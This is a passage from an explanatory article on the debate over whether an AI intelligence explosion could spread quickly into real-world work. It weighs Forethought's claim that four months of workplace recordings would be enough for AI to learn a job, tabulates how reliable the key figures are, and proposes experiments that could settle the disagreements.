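Those years all come from the same four months, however, so the recordings would include thousands of complete sales calls or repairs but no project that took two years. Some rare events would be missing too. A mishap that each worker encounters once in 30 years would appear about 11 times, but one that occurs once in 1,000 years of work would probably not appear at all.

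A recording also doesn't show what would have happened if the expert had acted differently. A doctor may order a test because a patient looks ill, or out of habit, and the video may look the same in both cases. Interviews could help, as could letting the AI practise under supervision, although practice takes more time and causes some mistakes.

Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice environments for AI developers, told Transformer that such recordings are too unstructured for current training methods. Reed suspects that months of recordings from a chip factory would only be a start, because the first attempt to use them would fail and engineers would have to learn how to handle this kind of data. McIntyre's objection applies to today's systems, so it doesn't refute Forethought's claim, which assumes a much better learner that an explosion has already produced. But the objection shows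 how much the claim depends on that assumption.

Four months seems a plausible learning time for short, common tasks with visible results if the learner is as efficient as a person, but it is probably too short for work with long delays or rare crises. Companies might also refuse to share recordings that reveal what makes them competitive. Forethought suggests exclusive agreements, under which the AI would use a company's data only for that company. It guesses that AI could learn most work in competitive industries within a year of an explosion.

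### Observations that would separate the views

Few of the figures in this debate are direct measurements.

| Figure | Status | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Almost half of accepted programs fail human review | Measured | Covers only software |
| Fourfold gain in engineers' productivity | Self-reported | Probably too high |
| σ of 2.58 or −0.10 | Fitted | Assumes a constant ratio of research to training compute |
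| Return to research of 1.89 for language models | Fitted | Very wide range |
| 15% gain needed per index point | Calculated from fitted trends | Depends on how fast software efficiency grows |
| Explosion in 49% of simulated cases | Calculated from assumed ranges | Leaves out compute for experiments |
| ρ between −0.2 and 0 | Guessed | Relies on Davidson's judgement of what a plausible ceiling is |
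| Data shortages less than double the time | Guessed | Assumes a roughly constant handicap |
| Four months of recordings are enough | Guessed | Assumes a learner that doesn't exist yet |

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. A simpler version would be to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers and the same compute. Whitfill and Wu's first model predicts 47% faster progress if labour and compute have equal weights, and their second predicts no gain, so even rough answers could help to choose between them.

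Doubling the number of researchers couldn't settle whether ρ is 0 or −0.5, because the predicted gains differ by only four percentage points. A hundredfold increase in labour would speed up progress 10-fold if ρ is 0 and 3.3-fold if it is −0.5. A company couldn't hire enough people to test this, but it could give some teams a hundred times as many AI agents while keeping their compute for experiments the same.

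Companies could also measure how much of their progress comes from better data by training an old algorithm and a new one, each once on old data and once on new data, for a total of four training runs. If the new algorithm did much better than the old one on the old data, that would support Forethought's expectation that software can make up for missing data. If most of the improvement came from the new data, that would support Reed, who thinks better data explains most past gains.

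Settling the dispute over transfer requires a test outside the data centre. Researchers could develop several learning methods using only digital tasks, rank them by how little data they need, and then have each one learn the same physical task from the same small set of real examples. Forethought's view implies that the ranking would largely hold, while Reed's implies that it would not.

A trial in a single occupation could test the claim about recordings. An AI could learn from one, two and four months of video, and experienced workers could judge its performance on new cases after each stage. If it reached their level, recordings would be enough for that job. If it stopped improving well below that level but improved again once it could practise, it would have needed feedback from its own actions.
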